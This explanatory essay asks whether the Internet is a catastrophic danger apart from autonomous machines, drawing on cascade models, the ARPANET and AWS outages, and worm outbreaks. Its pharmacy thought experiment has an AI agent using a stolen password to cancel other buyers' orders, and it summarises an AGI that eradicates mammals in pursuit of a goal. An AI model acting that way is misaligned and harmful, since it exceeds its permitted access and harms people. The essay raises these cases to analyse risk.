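# Is the fast-growing Internet a danger separate from autonomous machines?

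## What the claim says and what would make the danger separate

The Internet is the worldwide network of separately owned networks that exchange data under shared technical rules, called protocols, together with the services that run on it. Most people who worry about the Internet worry about particular abuses, such as fraud or ransomware. Some writers on global catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide, make the more general claim that a fast-growing system that nobody designed or controls as a whole could do great harm of its own. Put simply, they claim that the Internet could cause a catastrophe even if no autonomous machine ever misbehaved.

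An autonomous machine is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The kind that now gets most attention is the AI agent, which is built on an AI model and can use tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The definition excludes much ordinary automation, such as a thermostat, which has one fixed response to cold, or a router, which forwards data between networks by rules its owner set. If these counted, nearly every software fault would be the work of autonomous machines, leaving little to argue about. Worms, programs that copy themselves across a network without a person's help, are harder to classify. A simple worm follows fixed instructions, but one that picks its targets and varies its methods comes close to choosing its own actions.

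A critic can deny either that the danger is separate from that of the machines or that it is large. The people who built the network disagree about this. In The Independent's *‘Father of the internet’ reveals the reasons he fears for its future*, Vint Cerf, who helped to create the Internet, warned that people rely on a technology more fragile than they realise, often with no alternative when it breaks. He was less worried about the power of AI than some other technologists, though he was uneasy about letting software take actions that its users might not understand. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who helped to build the foundations of the web, pointed out at the same event that the Internet had survived everything so far, including the rush online in 2020, and called AI "potentially more dangerous". Neither predicted a catastrophe from the network alone, but from the same fifty years of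 history they came close to ranking the two dangers in opposite orders.

### How the Internet works

Tens of thousands of organisations, including telephone companies, universities, governments and cloud firms, run the networks that make up the Internet. Each sets the rules for its own equipment. Under the Internet Protocol, the most basic of the shared rules, a sending computer splits data into packets and marks each with the numerical address of its destination. Every network along the way passes the packet on towards that address. Standards bodies publish the protocols, and other bodies hand out names and addresses, but none of them can order a company to change its router settings.

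To pass a packet on, a network needs to know which of its neighbours leads to the destination. Networks learn this through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. The neighbours add themselves to the path and repeat the announcement to their own neighbours, until distant networks have one or more paths to choose from. Each network chooses by its own policy, often taking the cheapest path. The basic protocol does not require proof that an announcement is true, so a typing error at one company can pull in traffic from another continent. Many operators now check announcements against signed records of who holds which addresses, but others do not, and the usual check covers only the network at the start of the path.

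People mostly use names instead of numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names into addresses. A lookup can begin at the root servers, which point to the servers for an ending such as .org, which point to the servers for a particular name. Computers along the way keep copies of the answers for a set time, so most lookups never reach the root. If the records for a name go wrong, people may be unable to reach the service behind it even though it is still running.

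Ownership of the computers behind Internet services is much more concentrated than ownership of the networks, which is widely dispersed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing, meaning storage and processing that customers use over the Internet. A business that has never signed a contract with any of the three may still depend on one of them through a supplier. This concentration can lead to correlated failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a fault. If a payment service used by a thousand shops breaks, the network cannot route around it the way it routes packets around a broken cable.

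### What is growing

Some things about the Internet are still growing fast, but others no longer are. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard count of users. ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, were using the Internet in 2026, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. The threshold for being a user is low, since ITU's *Indicator* 17.8.1 includes anyone who has used the Internet from any location in the last three months.

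ITU counted 50 million people online in 1995, 1 billion in 2005 and 3 billion in 2015, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. The number rose twentyfold in the first decade and threefold in the second. It has roughly doubled since 2015, and in the latest year it grew by about 3 per cent. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) puts the share of humanity online at 15 per cent in 2005, 25 per cent in 2009 and 50 per cent in 2019. At 76 per cent, the share cannot double again, so a case for danger based on the rising number of people online fits the Internet of twenty years ago.

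ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) put Internet traffic in 2025 at 7.3 zettabytes over fixed lines and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile networks. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Since 2021, fixed traffic had grown by an average of 16 per cent a year and mobile traffic by 19 per cent. At 16 per cent a year, traffic doubles in under five years.

The number of connected devices is also rising quickly, though estimates of it differ widely. IoT Analytics (2026), a market-research firm, counted 21.1 billion devices in the "Internet of Things" at the end of 2025, 13 per cent more than a year before. The term covers devices such as sensors, meters, cameras and industrial machines, and businesses accounted for 45 per cent of the total. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) reproduced an earlier forecast by the same firm of 39 billion devices in 2030. *Operators must adapt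 their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gave a 2025 total of little more than 4 billion connections, rising to over 8 billion by 2034. The fivefold gap between the 2025 totals probably comes from what each firm includes. Saunders was writing about connections as a source of revenue for telecoms operators, and a camera on home Wi-Fi earns them nothing extra. Both counts are rising, but the absolute numbers should carry little weight in any argument.

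None of these figures shows whether the network is doing anything new. Most of the added traffic is probably more of what the network already carried, such as video, and the danger does not grow in proportion to the amount of video. Vietnam Investment Review's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026) relays estimates from Ericsson, a maker of network equipment, that mobile data traffic grew by 22 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and that video makes up almost 80 per cent of it.

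A better sign of change would be the share of traffic that programs start by themselves, with no person waiting for the result. ITU and Ericsson do not count that share separately. The closest figure they offer is Ericsson's measurement of generative AI (AI that produces text and images) on one operator's mobile network, where its share of traffic rose from 0.06 to 0.31 per cent in eighteen months. Ericsson's researchers warned against assuming the same growth elsewhere, and much of this traffic may be people typing questions to chatbots, so it is a weak proxy for autonomous machines. It does follow a different pattern from earlier traffic, with about 30 per cent flowing from the user's device to the network, compared with the usual 10 per cent or so. Erik Ekudden, Ericsson's chief technology officer, added that personal AI agents were not yet in use at any scale.

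The amount of traffic on the Internet is a poor measure of its danger. An instruction to open a valve or cancel a shipment takes far less data than a second of video. Whether the Internet could cause a catastrophe depends on how much of ordinary life stops when the network stops, and on what can act through the network while it works. Both could change a great deal with little change in traffic.

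### Two programmes for two dangers

Writers on catastrophic risk once listed the Internet and AI as different problems. The Lifeboat Foundation, which collects proposals for protecting humanity, lists InternetShield and AIShield separately among the current programmes on its home page, alongside others for asteroids, biological weapons and nanotechnology.

Akman, Tallinn and Werbos, in *InternetShield*, wrote about attacks on or through the network. The text has no date, but the newest item in its references is from December 2008. It sorts attacks into six kinds:

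- distributed attacks, in which an attacker commandeers thousands of other people's computers
- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money
- attacks on the physical equipment
- tailored break-ins at one chosen target
- attacks from a few sources on many targets
- attacks on software that the network itself needs, such as DNS

Akman and his co-authors ranked distributed attacks as the most serious threat then known. They set physical attacks aside because they considered such a dispersed network fairly immune to them. They thought an attack on hospitals or electric utilities could already kill people. Their only scenario of mass death was hypothetical and involved an attacker altering the output of "nanofactories" all over the world, which would be future machines for building things at very small scales.

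In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov described how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any intellectual task that a person can, might harm people. An AGI's makers might give it malevolent goals. It might have human-like drives and turn on people, which Bach and his coauthors considered unlikely for most designs. Or it might do terrible damage while pursuing a goal that sounded harmless. Their example is an AGI that eradicates malaria by eradicating all mammals.

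The remedies differ even more than the threats. Akman and colleagues wanted a treaty requiring every country to set up an emergency team with the power to make Internet providers cut off malicious sites. They also wanted more varied operating systems, so that one attack could not work everywhere, and ideally a new network to replace the old one. Bach and colleagues wanted AGIs with empathy, and regular checks on advanced systems for signs of self-awareness. Giving AGIs empathy would not stop a criminal gang with ten thousand hijacked computers, so to that extent the two sets of remedies address separate dangers.

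The division is less clean than the titles suggest, though, because each programme's most frightening scenario involves the other's danger. Under attacks on many targets, InternetShield describes a hypothetical specialised AI that improves itself and breaks into one computer after another, which is an autonomous machine by any definition. AIShield allows that an AGI might arise by accident from the interaction of complex subsystems, for instance "within the internet".

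InternetShield also does not fully support the plainest form of the claim, because nearly everything in it begins with an attacker. It supports the view that criminals and governments can make the Internet dangerous without autonomous machines, but offers much less evidence that an ownerless network could do great harm with nobody attacking it. A list of programmes is also weak evidence about the world, since it may reflect little more than who volunteered to write what.

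### Three tests

A separate danger, then, is a harm that can occur without any autonomous machine, or that could still occur if every such machine were safe. Three working tests help to sort particular cases, though none of the writers above proposed them.

1. The absence test: could the harm occur with no autonomous machine present?
2. The isolation test: could the machine do the same harm without the network?
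3. The safe-parts test: would making each machine safe prevent the harm?

A danger is separate if the answer to the absence test is yes or the answer to the safe-parts test is no. The isolation test alone cannot show that a danger is separate. If a machine needs the network to do its damage, the network is part of the cause, but perhaps only in the way that a road is part of the cause of a car crash.

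Suppose all the pharmacies in a country order insulin through one online service. An engineer there publishes a wrong DNS record, and the service becomes unreachable. The pharmacies' software follows a fixed rule to retry every few seconds, and the flood of retries brings down the backup service too. This is a small cascade, a failure that spreads because each part that fails overloads or disables others. Some patients go without insulin. No autonomous machine was present, so the answer to the absence test is yes, the isolation test does not apply, and no work on making autonomous machines safe would have helped. The danger is therefore separate, though the tests do not show whether anything like it could happen worldwide.

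In a second version of the story, the service works, but a wholesaler has told an AI agent to secure insulin at the lowest price, and the agent uses a stolen password to cancel other buyers' orders. Without the agent, the orders would stand. (A human thief could cancel them too, but InternetShield covers that sort of danger, which passes the absence test by itself.) An agent that used only honest means would have done no harm, so the answer to the safe-parts test is yes. The danger here belongs to the machine, though the agent could not have reached the orders without the network.

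In the last version, each pharmacy has its own agent, with the sensible instruction never to run out. When news of a late delivery spreads, every agent orders an extra week's supply within the same minute. The warehouse empties, and the agents respond by ordering more. None of them lied, stole or disobeyed. Pharmacists with telephones could have over-ordered in the same way, but over several days, with time for somebody to notice, so the result of the absence test is uncertain. The answer to the safe-parts test is no if "safe" means that a machine behaves well when examined alone.

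Here, a machine counts as safe if it does what its owner intends and harms nobody when it works alone. A critic could fairly object that an agent ignoring what a thousand others are about to do was never safe. But if "safe" meant never contributing to harm, whatever other agents are present, then safe machines would by definition prevent every harm that needs machines, and the test for a separate danger would be trivial. The definition used here favours the view that the danger is separate, so a reader who prefers a stricter one has reason to give the arguments for that view less weight.

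### Six views

The first four of the six main views treat the Internet as a danger in its own right, each for a different reason.

- A network can fail badly with no intelligence in it, because its parts depend on one another in ways that, as the computer scientists Danny Hillis and Bill Joy have suggested, nobody fully understands.
- Self-copying programs can spread through the network faster than people can stop them, whatever their makers intended.
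- The network itself could become a mind, a possibility that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included in his 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence.
- AI agents that deal with one another over the network can do harm together that no one of them would do alone.
- The danger lies in the autonomous machines, and the network only extends their reach.
- Engineers and operators have managed the Internet's growth for decades, and its failures have been limited and repairable.

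## The view that a network can fail badly with no intelligence in it

Much of the case for fearing the network as a machine comes from two people who helped to build it. Danny Hillis designed computers and co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Bill Joy co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and wrote software that put the Internet Protocol to work. In *The Coming Entanglement* (2012), a Scientific American interview with both men, they remembered when a programmer could hold a whole operating system in his head. Hillis argued that nobody can do that now, and that people know the Internet roughly as they know nature: they understand pieces of it and some general principles, but cannot predict in detail what the whole will do. Hillis, who used to be one of the experts, said that no expert understood all of it any more, though most people assume that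 one does.

Hillis gave an example from Australia, where he said election officials once could not tally the votes because somebody had switched off a machine in Silicon Valley. A programmer had copied sample code that referred to a Sun server, and nobody noticed until the server went down. Hillis gave no date or source, so the story is only an anecdote, though a plausible one. The only complication in it is that the system had a dependence nobody knew about.

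Joy complained that although the Internet's designers wanted plenty of spare routes, companies save money by putting their equipment in the same places, so a few very large nodes carry most of the traffic. He thought a fairly small number of cascading failures could take out 80 per cent of the capacity, though he offered no calculation. Hillis added that the original engineers had expected the telephone lines to fail and the other users to behave, and that the reverse was now true. Boing Boing's *Danny Hillis* records that he opened a talk the following year by holding up a 1982 directory of everybody in the world with an email address.

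Hillis and Joy both wanted a simpler, lower-performance network alongside the existing one, which people could understand and rely on for things like calling the fire brigade. Hillis argued for this in his talk, *The Internet could crash. We need a Plan B* (2013), and the Long Now Foundation's *Danny Hillis* reports his view that a backup would not be hard to build. Joy thought it would be hard to fund, because customers do not pay for reliability in normal times and he expected them to forget even a total collapse very quickly.

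Neither Hillis nor Joy claimed to know how bad a collapse would be. Hillis had correctly predicted that little would go wrong when computer clocks reached the year 2000, but he thought the network had since become much harder to understand. He could imagine a collapse making it hard to get food into cities, if not yet then perhaps within ten years, while Joy worried more about germs.

### Complexity and tight coupling

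In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that dangerous systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little slack and little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, some serious accidents are bound to happen however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

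The physicist Dirk Helbing extended this kind of argument to global networks. In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), he argued that strongly connected networks can become unstable without any outside shock. Even skilled decision-makers with all the data and technology they could want might still lose control of them, so he called for a fundamental redesign. He had been more hopeful about managing existing systems in a 2010 paper for the International Risk Governance Council, where he wrote that studying complex systems lets people anticipate some of these disasters and even use the systems' self-organising behaviour to make them sturdier.

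Perrow and Helbing give reasons to expect failures that no individual caused, but they do not say how large those failures would be. The claim that "some accidents are inevitable" is true both of a network that is down for an hour a year and of one whose failure disables a whole continent. The size of a failure depends on how far it spreads.

### How a failure spreads

Suppose four servers share a load of 240 units, so that each carries 60. If one fails, the other three must carry 80 each. If each has a capacity of 75, all three fail too. If each has a capacity of 85, they keep running, and customers may never notice. On an ordinary day the two systems look equally healthy. But the larger capacity protects against only one failure. If a second server breaks before anyone repairs the first, the remaining two must carry 120 each, and they fail as well.

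A cascade can also take several steps. If the three surviving servers can carry 78, 100 and 130 units and each receives 80, only the weakest fails at first. The other two then receive 120 each, which overloads the server with a capacity of 100. The last server then receives all 240 units and fails too. With two more units of capacity in the weakest server, none of the three would have failed.

In a real network the extra load spreads unevenly, because it depends on how the nodes are connected. Motter and Lai built a simple model of this in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*.

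1. Every node sends one unit of traffic to every other node by the shortest path. A node's load, L, is the number of shortest paths that run through it.
2. Each node has a capacity C = (1 + α)L, where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. In the four-server example, a capacity of 75 means α = 0.25, and the servers survive one failure only if α is at least one third.
3. One node fails. Traffic moves to the next-shortest paths, which changes the load on the nodes that remain.
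4. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again. The cascade ends when no node is over its limit.

Motter and Lai ran the model on artificial networks of about 5,000 nodes in which most nodes had few links and a handful had very many. The random failure of a node usually had little effect. But when every node had 20 per cent spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes set off a cascade that shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, such a removal shrank the largest connected piece by more than a fifth. No cascade occurred in a network where every node had exactly three links, even when spare capacity was as low as 5 per cent.

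They then tested a map of the Internet from January 2000, which had 6,474 nodes. Random failures rarely set off a cascade once spare capacity passed 5 per cent, but losing one well-chosen node could disconnect more than 20 per cent of the others, even when spare capacity was as high as 40 per cent. The power grid of the western United States did worse, losing more than half of its largest connected piece after one such attack even when every node could carry double its usual load.

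Later simulations suggest that a cascade would be hard to foresee. *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks* (2022) compares two nodes with similar loads in a standard test grid. When one failed, it brought down nearly 40 per cent of the nodes, while the other brought down only a few. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) describes a cascade in a model of the British grid that jumped to lines far from the original break, where an operator watching only the neighbouring equipment would have missed it. This gives Hillis some support, because the researchers could foresee the damage only with a map of the whole network, and nobody has a complete and current map of the Internet.

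The 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to the real Internet. In the model, an overloaded node fails permanently, whereas a real router drops some packets and most sending computers respond by slowing down. Networks also choose paths by cost and contract, and often not by length. The model fits a power grid better, because equipment there switches itself off when overloaded.

### Two networks that need each other

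Hillis told Scientific American that the power grid was starting to depend on the Internet, which itself runs on electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. In their model, each power station depends on one particular computer for control, and that computer depends on the same station for power. A station or computer keeps working only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

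If some power stations fail at random, their computers stop. This cuts other computers off from the main body of the computer network, so they stop too. Their stations then fail, which breaks up the power network further. The damage passes back and forth between the two networks until it stops spreading or nothing is left working.

For networks with random links, the mathematics is short. Let a be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, and S the fraction still working at the end. Then, after some rearrangement of the equations in the paper:

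- for a single network, S = p(1 − e^(−aS))
- for two interdependent networks, S = p(1 − e^(−aS))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the main body. It is squared because a node in the pair needs such a link in both networks.

When S is small, the bracket is roughly aS. For a single network, the right-hand side is then about paS, which is larger than S whenever pa is above 1. Even a tiny main body can therefore hold together, and the network shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. For the pair, the right-hand side is about pa²S², which is much smaller than S when S is small enough. A small main body therefore cannot hold together, and once the working part shrinks below a certain size, it disappears altogether.

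Buldyrev and his co-authors put the threshold for the pair at 2.4554/a, where a is the average number of links per node, compared with 1/a for a single network. The threshold is the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial damage to prevent total collapse. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main connected body until the initial damage reaches 75 per cent, while the pair collapses at about 39 per cent. At that point, the share of nodes still working in the pair drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to zero.

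If the initial damage is 50 per cent, a single network with four links per node would settle with 40 per cent of its nodes working. In the pair, the working share falls from 50 per cent to 40, then 25, then 13, and then zero.

A single network with a few very well-connected nodes withstands random failures better than one whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. Surprisingly, the reverse is true when two networks depend on each other, because a well-connected node in one may rely on a node in the other that has hardly any links and fails early.

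These results depend on the assumption that no node can work without its partner. But data centres have batteries and diesel generators, and staff can run many power stations by hand for a while. The sudden collapse is therefore best understood as what could happen after the backups run out, or where nobody installed any. It is still a good reason not to infer that the Internet and the grid are safe together from the record of each alone.

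### The dispute over hubs

The well-known idea that the Internet would fall apart if somebody attacked its hubs, the few nodes with very many links, owes much to *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási. They removed nodes from a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it, and removing about 3 per cent this way broke the map into fragments.

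Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the Internet's routers are not arranged this way. A router can process only so many packets a second, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so companies tend to merge many customers' traffic onto a few fast lines. The routers with the most links are therefore at the edge of the network, where they connect homes and offices, and losing one cuts off only its own customers. Doyle and colleagues checked this against Abilene, an American academic network that published the details of every router and link, and found no hubs in its core.

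They also built several artificial networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links, but arranged differently. A network with hubs at its centre could carry about 4.9 billion bits a second. One laid out as an engineer would design it could carry 576 billion, and even after heavy damage it carried more than the undamaged hub network.

The two groups were partly writing about different things. Albert and colleagues used a map in which each node was an entire network, such as a telephone company with routers in dozens of cities. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, written 18 years later, still cites their result as a finding about routers. Motter and Lai's Internet map also treated whole networks as nodes. To remove one of these nodes, an attacker would have to disable all of a company's routers at once. Bombs could hardly do that, though a bad setting sent to every router at the same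 time might. So Doyle and colleagues make the stronger case about routers and cables, but their reply does not rule out the sudden loss of a whole company's network.

Even at the level of companies, a network's resistance to cascading failures depends on more than its number of links. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three Internet maps with artificial networks that shared some of their features, and found that resistance also depended on finer details, such as whether well-connected nodes linked to one another.

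Doyle and his co-authors did think the Internet was fragile, but for another reason. Its protocols handle parts that "fail off", or disappear, by routing traffic around them. The protocols cope badly with parts that "fail on", staying connected and sending out harmful or false messages. Doyle and his co-authors were thinking mainly of malicious attacks, but parts can also fail on without an attack.

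### The ARPANET collapse of October 1980

On 27 October 1980, almost every switching computer on ARPANET, the American Defense Department's forerunner of the Internet, lost contact with the others. Rosen (1981) explained why in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*.

Each switching computer regularly sent out an update that listed its working lines and the delays on them. It numbered these updates from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. A computer that received an update compared the update's number with that of the last one it had accepted from the same sender. If the new number was ahead by up to 32 places, counting past 63 to 0 if needed, the computer treated the update as newer, stored it and passed it on to all its neighbours. Otherwise it threw the update away.

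Shortly before the collapse, machine number 50 and its neighbour, number 29, developed hardware faults. One of them probably changed single 1s to 0s in a number in its memory. In binary, 44 is 101100. Changing one 1 to 0 gives 101000, which is 40, and changing another gives 001000, which is 8. Three copies of the same update were now circulating, numbered 8, 40 and 44. Under the rule, 40 was newer than 8, 44 was newer than 40, and 8 was newer than 44. The machines kept replacing one copy with another and sending it to all their neighbours, so the three copies circulated indefinitely and used up nearly all of the computers' processing time and memory.

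The engineers had protected the updates against such errors in transit. They had not fully protected the tables in memory from which a computer rebuilt an update to resend it, because they judged that constant checking was not worth it for a fault that might occur once a year. They had also turned off the hardware's own error check after too many false alarms, and each of these choices was reasonable enough by itself.

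The few machines that the engineers restarted worked until they rejoined the network and received the bad updates again from their neighbours. Restarting every machine at once would have cured the problem instantly, but nobody had a way to do it. The engineers instead sent every machine an instruction to ignore number 50, which was out of service anyway. They worked out this remedy within an hour, but applying it took several more because most of the machines had no staff beside them and the control centre could reach them only through the failed network. The network had thousands of users, and Motherboard puts the whole outage at nearly four hours.

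Node 50 was off the network throughout. ARPANET could easily have run without it, but failed because of messages the node had left behind. Rosen proposed a small permanent repair, which was to treat an update as newer only if it was ahead by less than 32 places, but he would not promise that this would prevent related problems.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The Amazon failure began when two programs interfered with each other. Many services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rely on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find the database through DNS, the Internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of addresses for the database, and three copies of a program called the Enactor put the lists into effect. AWS ran the copies in separate locations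 so that the work could continue if one failed.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it reached the database's main address, because another Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one. The faster Enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. The database was still running, but its main address no longer pointed to any server, and the error left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

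Engineers traced the problem to the database's DNS records in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. The disruption continued for nearly twelve more hours.

| Time on 20 October (Pacific) | What went wrong after the first repair |
|---|---|
| 2.25 a.m. | The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its links with all of them at once. So many were waiting that renewals expired before it could finish them, and it fell further behind. |
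| 4.14 a.m. | With no established procedure to follow, engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. It recovered by 5.28 a.m. |
| 6.21 a.m. | A backlog of network settings slowed down the next system, so new servers started without working connections. |
| 6.52 a.m. | Engineers learned that automatic health checks were failing on healthy equipment, taking it out of service and putting it back. They switched off part of this automation at 9.36 a.m. |
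| 2.20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovered, though a few database customers waited until the next day. |

Servers already running before the fault kept working, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them. But for about an hour and a half, some users of an Amazon data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because the service looked up their identities in Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. InfoQ (2025) described a debate among engineers afterwards about whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

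The outage closely fits Perrow's account, because the spare Enactors, which were there for safety, made the overlap that caused it possible, and the health checks removed working equipment. It fits Joy's account less well. He had told Scientific American that people could no longer trace such failures to their causes, yet engineers traced both the 1980 and the 2025 failure within about an hour. Failures that nobody can explain produce fewer technical reports, though, so these two cases may make engineers look better at tracing causes than they are. Hillis's claim that nobody can predict what the whole system will do fits better than Joy's, since in both cases capable people had thought about the danger and guarded against a slightly different one.

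### Ordinary automation and the three tests

ARPANET's switching computers compared numbers by a fixed rule, and the Enactors copied lists. Neither chose its own actions to reach a goal, so both failures occurred without an autonomous machine. The answer to the absence test is yes, the isolation test does not apply, and the danger in both cases was separate from autonomous machines.

The Planner is harder to classify, because it monitored the state of the equipment and decided how to share out the traffic without anyone approving each list. If the Planner and the Enactors count as autonomous machines, the danger is still separate under the safe-parts test. Each program did what AWS intended when it worked alone, and the harm came from the timing of two Enactors together, so making each program safe in this sense would not have prevented the outage. A critic could fairly reply that a program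 that relies on an out-of-date check is defective, and that AWS could have found the defect by testing the Enactors side by side.

These cases give less support to the idea that the danger comes from the lack of an owner. A single control centre managed the ARPANET machines, and a single company owned every system that failed in Virginia. In both cases the people in charge could order the repair as soon as they knew what was needed.

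## The view that self-copying programs can outrun control

In the ARPANET collapse of 1980, computers kept copying three bad messages. Some writers fear something similar on a much larger scale. They argue that on a network where copying takes almost no effort, whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not anybody wants it.

Small differences in copying speed soon become large differences in number. Suppose one program doubles its numbers every hour and another every two hours, and each starts with a single copy on a network with plenty of room. After a day, the first outnumbers the second by 4,096 to one.

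### Copying, variation and selection

Biologists usually give three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, takes his version from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In plainer words than Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses, they are:

- copying: each generation resembles the one before
- variation: individuals differ from one another
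- selection: some variants leave more copies than others

Software on the Internet meets the first condition better than any animal does, and it clearly meets the third, since some programs spread to millions of machines while others disappear. Variation is harder to meet, because computers copy files almost perfectly and random errors usually stop a program from working. Nearly all the useful variation in ordinary software comes from people writing new versions.

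Programmers can build software that varies by itself. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs often still worked after a small random change. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a review of such systems, notes that experiments with Tierra typically start from a self-copying program written by hand. Ray's program had 80 instructions. Shorter programs soon appeared, including parasites that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had written the parasites, so Tierra met all three conditions. But its programs could run only inside the simulated computer, which Ray had designed to make evolution possible.

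### The Xerox worms

The first worms were meant to be useful. More than 100 computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto stood idle for much of the night, and Shoch and Hupp (1982) described their attempts to use them in *The "Worm" Programs*. A worm consisted of several segments, each running on a different computer, that regularly exchanged status messages. If one segment stopped responding, the others located an idle computer, sent it a restart request, and then sent it a copy of the program. A worm could not take over a computer that somebody was using, and Shoch and Hupp left out the software for writing to disks so that no worm could damage a colleague's files.

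One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed as it started. The worm was therefore always short of a segment, and kept trying new machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that made every worm on the network quit. It worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

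Worms could also grow too large without any corrupted code. If a fault split the network between the two segments of a worm, each segment registered the other as lost and started a replacement. When somebody repaired the fault, there were two worms. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and a separate "worm watcher" that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

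The corrupted copy was a kind of variation, but it could not reproduce, so nothing evolved. The worm got out of control just because it kept copying itself. Xerox regained control easily because it owned every machine and the programmers had planned for the worst case.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an Internet worm that had no emergency stop. The appeal court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) explained how it multiplied out of control. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to report one falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, all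 competing for its processor.

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that the worm infected several thousand computers and disrupted communication across the Internet. The worm also disrupted the response. At 12.34 a.m. on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted a warning that explained how to block some of the attacks. According to *A Tour of the Worm*, a timeline of the outbreak, the warning took almost two days to arrive because the operators of a computer on its route had disconnected the machine to fight the worm.

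### The equation of spread

A worm that tries addresses at random spreads much like a disease in a population where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. *Internet Quarantine* borrows the standard equation from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

- t is the time since the outbreak began.
- i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time t, from 0 to 1.
- di/dt is the rate at which that share is rising.
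- β (beta) is the contact rate, or the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time.
- 1 − i is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. It slows the growth because contact with an infected machine achieves nothing.

The solution is the logistic curve:

i(t) = e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. While i is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/β units of time. The curve flattens as the worm runs out of new machines to infect.

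The contact rate is β = rN/2^32, where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the total number of addresses. A worm therefore spreads twice as fast if twice as many machines run the vulnerable software.

The equation describes an average outbreak, but a worm that finds several vulnerable machines early by chance spreads faster. In *Internet Quarantine*'s simulations, a worm similar to 2001's Code Red infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines in four hours. In the fastest 5 per cent of outbreaks, it infected at least 80 per cent.

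### Slammer

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and early on each copy tried an average of about 4,000 addresses per second. Putting these numbers into the formula for β gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

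A worm that starts on one machine needs a little over 16 doublings to reach 75,000, because 2^16 is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes 138 seconds. This estimate ignores attempts to infect machines that already have the worm. Under the full equation, which includes them, only half of the machines are infected at 138 seconds, and 90 per cent at about 165 seconds.

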